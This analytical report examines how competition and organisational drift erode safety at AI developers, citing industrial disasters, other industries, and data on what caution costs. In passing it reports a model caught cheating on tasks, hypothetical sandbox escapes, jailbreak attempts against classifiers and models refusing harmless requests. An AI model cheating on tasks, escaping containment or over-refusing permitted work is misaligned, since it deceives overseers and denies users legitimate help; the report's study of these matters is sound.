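In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Arnold focused more on ordinary behaviour at work than on pay. He expected employees who doubt the risk to find ways around safety procedures or to comply in form only. For instance, a team might write its risk assessment after deciding to go ahead. A former worker at a biology lab had told him that staff there generally did as little for safety as they could get away with, while their leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could justify. That is one person's account, but Repenning and Sterman found something similar at a company that introduced a new development process without relaxing its deadlines. Engineers cut corners while appearing to follow the process. Managers blamed a lack of discipline, but the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. One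 of them thought the process was good, so people can work around a rule they believe in if they have too much else to do.

Staff may also have good reason to distrust the rules. Arnold conceded that many security procedures are just for show, and that engineers who have suffered from excessive testing are wary of more. Rasmussen (1997), who had studied industrial accidents for decades, concluded in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter. Even nuclear plant operators modify them, often sensibly given their workload, and civil servants can stage a strike simply by obeying every rule. A developer that wants staff to follow its safety rules therefore has to give them reasons to think the rules work, and each pointless rule makes the others less credible.

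A pause leaves capability teams idle. Arnold thought a company should decide in advance what these teams would do during one, and tell them. Otherwise they may fear for their jobs and make it harder for the company even to prepare for a pause. He had often seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations were tense. A developer could probably remove much of the fear by promising full pay during a pause, which would cost less than losing the staff.

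Some staff would still leave to continue the work at a less careful rival, so Arnold thought it most important to convince the people doing the most advanced work. One way is to hire people who already take the risk seriously. The work can also continue inside a company if the teams that build products or train larger models never accepted the plan.

Arnold wanted this organisational work to be one of a company's top three priorities, arguing that a company with ten top priorities has none. He also wanted the person in charge of it to have the chief executive's clear backing. He did not insist that it come first, because a successful developer also needs excellent researchers. One reader of the post replied that a company that ranks safety second will too often choose whatever ranks above it, while one that ranks safety first will probably never get started. The reader cited a case where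 managers feared that staff who had to both ship quickly and improve reliability would use each goal as an excuse for missing the other. Arnold agreed that a company can give its employees only one top priority, but thought a small leadership team could manage several.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing jobs offers a partial solution. Even if safety is not a company's top priority, the company can give some staff safety as their main duty. Those staff need enough power to stop a project that everyone else wants to finish.

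### Drifting towards an accident

A company can become less careful without anyone deciding that it should. Rasmussen pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers try to keep the company away from bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to save effort. Everyone tries small variations in how they do things, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last. Unless something counteracts these pressures, work moves steadily towards the safety boundary.

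Rasmussen applied this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none of them could see how their choices combined. He found the same kind of drift in court reports on the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. All three cases ended badly, so they can't show how often companies under the same pressure drift and then recover.

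Several safeguards together can hide the drift, because nobody sees any harm when one fails and another works. AI developers rely on this defence in depth. If a classifier lets a dangerous request through and account monitoring catches it, staff may feel little urgency about fixing the classifier, and the developer comes to depend on the monitoring more than anyone planned.

Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while they last. He preferred to show people exactly where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. This would be hard with frontier models, because tests before release don't reliably predict how risky a model will be, and crossing the boundary even once might be catastrophic.

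The best-known study of drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which disintegrated 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, had failed. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at lift-off. A presidential commission blamed NASA managers, who had overridden the engineers under pressure to keep to the schedule.

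The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to confirm this. But in an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she found that managers and engineers had agreed for years that the boosters were safe enough to fly. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the assessments that supported the earlier launches (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

Each time engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. When the next flight returned safely, that judgement became the standard for the next decision. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) calls the first of these decisions the critical one, because the engineers had expected no damage. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and staff took this as a sign that they understood the problem. Vaughan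 calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

Incentives played a part, and they didn't depend on bonuses for speed. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a programme that would largely pay for itself, so its funding depended on frequent launches. Its engineering culture also demanded hard data for any recommendation, so a bad feeling about the O-rings didn't count. As long as the data showed the boosters were safe, engineers couldn't hold up the schedule to find out why the rings were eroding. In effect, those who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because if they failed the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas the O-ring damage "didn't have serious economic consequences."

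Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake by people who followed the rules, not from misconduct. If she is right, neither changing how a company pays its staff nor finding staff who care will be enough to prevent drift. NASA's engineers cared, and the agency had several safety organisations and a four-stage review before each launch, but none of this stopped the flights. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam damaged its wing, and the official inquiry reached findings much like Vaughan's.

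An AI developer sets a precedent when it finds that a model has escaped its sandbox and rates the incident as minor. The rating may well be correct, but there is a risk that staff will compare the next escape with this one rather than with their original expectation that there would be none.

### When care pays

Some incentives, such as professional pride, favour care. Pride fits into Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people do a certain amount of work because they like it. An engineer who would be ashamed of a sloppy test doesn't need a bonus to test carefully. But what engineers take pride in depends on what their profession admires. NASA's engineers were proud of their rigour, which is partly why they gave so little weight to doubts they couldn't quantify.

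Reputation can reward care if outsiders can see it. Customers may pay more for a dependable model, and a researcher may get a better job because colleagues trust her results. But customers often can't judge a developer's most important precautions because they are internal. Liability can encourage some of these precautions, since a court can examine records that customers never see. However, the threat of damages protects much less against a catastrophe that the company could never pay for.

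Personal blame can make people too cautious. Someone who signs off a release may lose her job if it causes an accident, while hardly anyone will blame her for the benefits that customers miss during a delay. A developer could use this to counter the incentives for speed by putting a named person in charge of approving each release. But the blame often falls on the wrong people. Rasmussen noted that after an accident it is easy to find a driver, pilot or operator who broke a formal rule by following normal practice. The managers who set the budgets and deadlines are further from the event, so the fear of blame affects them less.

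Careful work can also save time eventually. Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which companies that seriously committed to quality management outperformed their competitors, because fixing the cause of a defect avoids later repairs. But output falls before it rises, and the delay ranges from a few months for a simple process to several years for a complex one such as product development. Fewer than 10% of the thousand largest US companies had a well-developed programme, even though the methods were widely known. A frontier developer has a stronger reason than most to give up early, because its rivals may release a better model before the investment pays off.

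## What experiments and other industries show about speed under competition

Economists expect people in a race to take less care. Researchers have tested this in laboratory games and in industries that keep good records of both speed and quality. Competition usually makes people hurry, and hurried work is usually worse, though the effects range from slight to large. The best software teams, however, have been both faster and more reliable than their peers.

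### A laboratory race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an AI race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5, and then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

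The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Both players also earned points in every round. They got 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Unsafe moves could cause a setback only at the end of the race, and only for players who won or tied. A player who had a setback lost everything she had earned in the race. Her risk was the share of her moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

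Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they raced. But players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time in both groups, and their appetite for risk made no detectable difference.

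The researchers added the 10% group after the other two had finished playing, and its players were unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups differed in more than the level of risk, because the 10% group played later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

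The payoffs help explain why a higher maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player who always plays safe against a rival who does the same will tie and get 59 points. If she makes a single unsafe move, she wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 90%, that move gives her a 10% chance of losing everything, so she can expect about 99 points. With a maximum of 60%, she can expect 103. Getting slightly ahead greatly increased a player's expected score in both groups, so the failed prediction is weak evidence that people ignore danger.

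### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was imitation. When a player had just played safe, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just played unsafe (regression coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. If a pair is reckless throughout, each player's unsafe moves will tend to follow the other's even if neither is reacting. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. But this correction may remove too much, because some pairs become reckless by copying each other's unsafe moves.

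The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a regression where position has the same effect on everyone, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. The fullest regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players had just done. Adding up its coefficients gives the following results.

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe move, for each step further behind |
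|---|---|
| Both safe | 34% higher |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 16% lower |
| Both unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind seems to have made players riskier when both had been careful, but not when they were already taking risks. Even the 34% figure is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's opening move. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because the players who were ahead had often got there by being unsafe.

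Fernández Domingos and Han built a model to interpret these patterns. Four strategies compete in it: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with either a safe or an unsafe one. If players strongly favour the strategies that earn the most, the model predicts mostly unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, and mostly safe openings followed by copying at 90%. Real players' behaviour differed much less between groups. The model fits it only if successful strategies spread slowly and players often switch at random, so the model adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

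Imitation could also favour caution, since players were less likely to act unsafely after a rival had acted safely. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies can restrain each other if they find out soon enough what the other is doing. Players in the experiment learned their rival's move after every round, but AI developers can see each other's releases and little of the work that leads up to them.

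The experiment leaves out the shared hazard of AI development. Each player risked only her own earnings, so a rival's recklessness could make her lose the prize but could not cause her a setback. Formal models suggest that a shared hazard would weaken the motive for care, but this experiment can't measure by how much. A £2 prize is also not much like the rewards for leading the AI industry.

### Who gambles in a contest

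Other research on contests also suggests that people gamble when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise tournament experiments in which people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the reward. But the people furthest behind don't always take the most risk. *Interim rank, risk taking, and performance in dynamic tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce a weight before they try to lift it, which separates the risk an athlete chose from how well the lift went. Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. If companies behave similarly, developers just behind the leaders will be the most tempted to cut corners.

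Tiokhin and Derex (2019) ran an experiment that was more like research. Players gathered information and then guessed the answer to a puzzle. Some could take as long as they liked, while others could lose their reward to a faster competitor. The players with a competitor showed no clear sign of working harder. They saved time by gathering less information before guessing, and they were wrong more often.

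### Races to publish protein structures

Scientists face this choice in practice, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effect of this competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and how well each finished structure fits those data. Hill and Stein could therefore compare how carefully scientists carried out thousands of similar projects, regardless of how important each one was.

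They expected the most valuable proteins to attract the most competition. They used what was known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations had about a 10% chance of being the subject of a race between teams, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-value structures two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years. But the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between the median and the 25th percentile.

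Hill and Stein tested whether quality is lower for important proteins because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for each protein's size, the best available sign of difficulty, shrank the gap in quality by only a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their quality should have fallen just as steeply on the high-value proteins, but it fell less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations of quality and just over four months of work, to competition. They consider the quality figure conservative because the publicly funded groups may race a little too.

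The same senior scientist also tended to produce lower-quality structures on more valuable projects than on less valuable ones, so the explanation can't just be that careless people choose famous proteins. An AI company that hires careful people should therefore expect them to become less careful when a rival is close.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results, and told them at random that a competing team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected competition planned to finish in 11 months, about a third less than the 17 months planned by the others. They planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. Answers from a wider group of more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields, including structural biology, were broadly similar. However, the projects were imaginary,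 and only about 8% of the people contacted across all the fields replied. People may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

Teams that lose such a race can still receive much of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals. Competition may therefore reduce care among AI developers even if, as Askell and colleagues suggested, being first brings only a modest advantage.

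Later scientists closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality by producing better versions of the same structures. Improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take longer. An AI company can also release a product early and fix it later, though it may likewise spend more than if it had waited. But it can't recover model weights that someone has copied, or undo a catastrophe.

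### Drug approvals before a deadline

A deadline can have a similar effect even without a rival. A 1992 law set time limits for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the strongest kind the FDA requires.

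These estimates are much less certain than the ones for proteins. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the true multiple for withdrawals could plausibly lie between 1.3 and 27.8. FDA officials also disputed some of the data. And the agency did not choose at random which drugs to approve late. Drugs with difficult applications probably take longer to review, and they may cause more problems after approval however careful the review is.

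The study is still relevant to AI companies, because a developer that commits to a launch date puts its testers under deadline pressure similar to that on the FDA's reviewers. The developer could reduce this pressure by announcing the date only after the tests are complete, though rivals may then announce first.

### Airlines short of money

Competition can also reduce safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less to spend on it. Airlines choose how much to spend on maintenance and training and when to replace old aircraft. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether they economise on these when profits fall. It compared accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident also reduces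 profits.

Airlines with margins one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. These figures include any accident that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

The estimate on its own falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so good management, which might make an airline both profitable and safe, is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

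The effect was strongest among small airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents and, in the 1980s, 4% to 8% fewer reports of lesser hazards. The largest airlines showed no clear link between profits and accidents. Rose suggests this may be because they can borrow more easily, outsiders know more about their safety, or the government inspects them more strictly.

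Frontier developers can raise money as the large airlines can, but they have no equivalent of the aviation regulator. If money protects the large airlines, it may also protect developers, at least while investors remain willing to fund them. Developers are more exposed if the airlines' protection comes from inspection instead.

In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airline routes and fares but kept its safety rules. Competition increased greatly, and Rose found no sign that accidents became more likely afterwards. After allowing for differences in airlines' operations, accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the whole period. A bad year's profits therefore raised accident rates by about as much as one year of general progress in aviation lowered them. Companies can compete hard and still become safer if technology improves quickly and a regulator enforces minimum standards.

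### Why fast software teams were often more reliable

Software provides the best-known evidence against a tradeoff. Google's DORA programme surveys software teams about how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail and how quickly the team recovers. *DORA 2025* (2025), an article on DevOps.com, reports that in an early survey the best teams could release hundreds of times a day and still had lower failure rates than their peers. Until then, many managers had assumed that working faster made teams sloppier.

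Speed and caution can go together because releasing often is partly a way of being careful. A team that releases one small change at a time can test it automatically, see at once if it causes a problem and reverse it within minutes. A team that releases three months of changes together has to search the whole batch to find a fault.

But a manager can't use a comparison between teams to predict what will happen if she orders her own team to go faster. People with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars because they are richer, even though anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Similarly, a team with good tests and skilled engineers can be faster and more reliable than a team without them, but it would still become less reliable if it skipped its tests.

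The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in the summer of 2025. Of these, 90% used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025). In the previous year's survey, teams that used more AI delivered less software. In 2025, such teams delivered more, but their releases were still less stable. Harvey, of the DORA team, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see output improve before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster.

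DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of badly run ones. If that is right, AI should widen the gap between teams, and the average result may not apply to the best of them. The survey can't show directly whether the old pattern among elite teams has survived. DORA stopped ranking teams from low to elite in 2025 and now sorts them into seven types, using eight measures that include burnout and friction, as RedMonk explains. All of these surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own teams, and the 2025 answers predate the AI tools of 2026.

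If stability does catch up once people learn to use a new tool, the problem is only temporary for software companies. It may last longer for frontier developers, because their staff are often the first to use each new model and may have to adapt to the next tool before they have learned to use the last one safely.

### When a developer can be both faster and safer

Most companies waste some time that they could save without giving up any safety. Suppose an AI developer takes 60 days to test a new model. Staff spend 25 of those days waiting for meetings or free computers, and another 15 running tests by hand that a program could run overnight. Only the remaining 20 days go to work that might reveal a danger. By eliminating the waiting and automating the manual tests, the developer could save 40 days. It could then use 10 of them for extra testing and still release the model a month earlier.

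Once it has done all this, better practices can't save any more time. Going any faster means cutting into the 30 days of useful testing. The research on protein structures and the software surveys don't contradict each other, because Hill and Stein estimated what happens when the same kinds of scientists, using similar methods, feel more pressure to hurry, while DORA compared teams with very different methods.

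Better methods can also move the limit, as new technology did in aviation. Anthropic's revision of the biology classifier for Fable 5 is a small example in AI, but it came only after the launch. A company can therefore face a tradeoff this month that it could have avoided by starting earlier. Staying near the limit is also harder in AI than in most industries, because methods that were good enough for one model may not work on a more capable one.

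Most mistakes in software are small and reversible, which is another advantage that AI developers only partly share. Software teams can release a change to a few users, watch what happens and learn from each failure how much testing they need. An AI developer can do the same with a chat interface or a classifier, but not safely with a model that might escape its sandbox or help someone build a weapon, because even one failure could do too much harm. For such a model, the developer must decide how much testing is enough without having seen the accident it is trying to prevent, and a manager in a hurry can easily argue that the last few tests were unnecessary.

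## What caution costs an AI company in time, money and performance

Engineers have measured some of the drawbacks of caution, such as how much computing power a safeguard uses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Developers produced many of these measurements themselves, using their own models and customers. Anthropic has also told investors how long it held back one model for security reasons. For other drawbacks there are only warnings or estimates, often from people who benefit if the drawbacks look large or small. Estimates of how far a company would fall behind if it stopped development altogether are still extrapolations.

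### Performance lost to safety training

Researchers first noticed an alignment tax when they began training models on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that this training made OpenAI's model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, but that mixing in pre-training data recovered most of the loss. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* that only their small models got worse, and that their two largest did as well as before or better.

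Safety training can also reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an open reasoning model extra safety training. Training on examples that included reasoning about a harmful request before the response lowered the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 7 percentage points, but the model still complied with many harmful requests. After training on blunt refusals instead, it complied with almost none, but its accuracy fell by roughly 30 points.

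Much of that loss in reasoning ability came from using full retraining to make the models safe. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used a technique that makes only small, restricted changes to a model's weights. Their models became about as safe as fully retrained ones and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability.

Both teams added safety training to a finished open model, while a frontier developer can train for safety and capability together and try many mixtures. The teams' figures therefore show that safety training can greatly reduce capability, but they are weak evidence of how much capability Anthropic's or OpenAI's models lose. A better test would compare a released model with a version that had no safety training. Anthropic could run something close to this test because it already keeps a version without safeguards for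 its risk tests.

A developer may also spend more on computing to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that monitors can spot bad intentions in it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. They call this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

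### Classifiers and wrongly refused requests

The clearest evidence that safeguards are coming to need less computing power comes from Anthropic's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers against 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a design that uses less computing power in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A very small classifier checks the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier that needs more computing power.

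| Cost to Anthropic | Classifiers of January 2025 | Classifiers of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary traffic refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). If half of that went on serving customers, these percentages imply that the older classifiers would have added about $1.1 billion to the bill and the newer ones about $45 million.

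Safeguards can become more disruptive again when a new model is capable of more harm. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch, about a hundred times the 0.05% figure. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a session contains many requests and the Fable 5 safeguards covered more subjects. But Fable 5 did launch with much broader restrictions than the classifiers of January 2026, which were a mature defence against familiar dangers.

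Models also refuse harmless requests when no classifier is involved. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested dozens of models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. The models that refused more of the harmful requests mostly refused more of the harmless ones too. Developers can reduce unnecessary refusals with better training. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made 45% fewer of them than the previous version. Like the classifier results, that figure came from the company's own tests, so outsiders have to trust its judgement of which refusals were unnecessary.

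### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

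OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI confirmed in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. Those months included improving the model as well as testing it, so comparing them with one week of testing somewhat exaggerates the cut in testing time.

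More evidence of short deadlines came within days of the Financial Times article. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It still caught the model trying to cheat on 1 to 2% of its task attempts. A short test can therefore find real problems, though nobody knows what else a longer one would have found.

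Automation could explain a large saving if most of the old six months went on repetitive work. But it can't replace the time people need to think of new ways a model might be dangerous, and a tester might take two months to discover one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that METR finds the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly difficult to measure. One reason is that the tasks are long. To test a model on work that takes a skilled person three days, somebody has to design the work and find out how long people take to do it.

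### How far behind a pause would leave a developer

A delay sets a developer back further when its rivals are improving quickly. METR tracks this progress by measuring models' time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

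Suppose several developers start with the same time horizon, and one stops completely while the others keep doubling theirs every 3.6 months. After d months, the others' time horizon is 2^(d/3.6) times that of the developer that stopped.

| Length of the stop | Rivals' level, as a multiple of the stopped developer's | Rivals' time horizon if all began at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 | 29.5 hours |
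| One month | 1.21 | 33 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 | 86 hours |

A two-week delay would put the developer about 9% behind its rivals in time horizon, which its customers might not notice. After a three-month delay, its rivals' time horizon would be about 1.8 times as long as its own. If the developer then resumed at the same pace as its rivals, it would stay three months behind and that ratio would not change.

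Faster progress also means that a developer can fall further behind its rivals during a long test. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, a developer that stopped for six months, the time OpenAI gave GPT-4's testers, would have left its rivals with time horizons 1.8 times as long as its own. At the pace of late 2026, they would be 3.2 times as long. These figures are upper limits, because a developer doesn't stop all other work while it tests one model, but they help explain why long tests have become harder to defend inside a company.

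The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month figure is off by up to 10%, the multiple after a three-month stop is between 1.7 and 1.9. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects every developer's models equally would not change the relative gap between them. METR (2026) reports a similar uncertainty from its limited set of tasks, often a factor of two in either direction. A 9% gap between two models would be very hard to detect with measurements this uncertain.

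Equal multiples don't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. A developer that falls behind by a factor of 1.8 today therefore has more work to do to catch up than one that fell behind by the same factor when horizons were a few minutes long.

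A company that pauses may fall less far behind its rivals in useful work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If ability at real work takes twice as long to double as METR's measure, a three-month pause leaves rivals ahead by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8.

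### Why a real pause costs less or more

In practice, pauses are usually partial. A developer that delays one training run can keep improving its data and software, refining models it has already trained and adding computing power. It can also learn from what its rivals publish. In Gan's model, even halving capability research throughout the takeoff period set a developer back only about four months.

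In Gan's model of the contest for commercial leadership, three evenly matched developers each have a 33% chance of winning. A developer that falls three months behind the other two has about a 28% chance, while one that falls two weeks behind still has more than 32%. The percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short delay rarely decides who leads.

A pause sets a company back further if it also covers the company's internal use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is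 recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

If AI accounts for all of the doubling, a developer whose staff worked for three months without AI would make half the usual progress. It would fall as far behind as if it had stopped for six weeks, leaving rivals about 1.3 times ahead. The gap could also grow after the pause, because rivals would be using better models for their research. A full stop can therefore set a developer back further than the table shows if AI keeps speeding up its own development.

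Outside scrutiny also carries a commercial risk, since evaluators see information that competitors would like to have. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions limited what rivals could learn from the assessment, but they also left the public with less evidence for its conclusions.

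A company that pauses can also lose staff and customers, and a capability measure doesn't include those losses. A customer who switches to a rival during a three-month delay may not return when it ends.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must warn investors in its prospectus about what could go wrong, and investors can sue if it hides something important. A prospectus is therefore fairly reliable about past events, but it is a poor guide to how likely each risk is, because listing every conceivable danger protects the company. The risk section takes up about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

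The table separates the costs of caution that Anthropic has already incurred from those it only warns about. It draws on the prospectus as reported by Nolan and by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

| Kind of cost | What has happened | What Anthropic warns could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | It delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft | Its models could improve more slowly than its rivals' |
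| Customers | President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology | Other customers could delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts |
| Political standing | The Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk | The dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule |

Anthropic also warned that safety measures could affect its revenue growth, without putting a figure on the loss. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. As a rough upper estimate, a month's delay would have reduced that quarter's revenue by about $2 billion, assuming that all the growth depended on new models and that the delay pushed all of it back by a month. The true loss would probably be much smaller, because customers keep paying for existing models and revenue also grows for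 other reasons. Anthropic could afford even the upper estimate, since it had about $131 billion on hand.

The delay to pre-training is the best-documented setback from caution in the prospectus, but the size of the loss is uncertain. By METR's measure, a company that stops completely for one month leaves its rivals 21% ahead. Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its work could continue, so it probably lost less than that.

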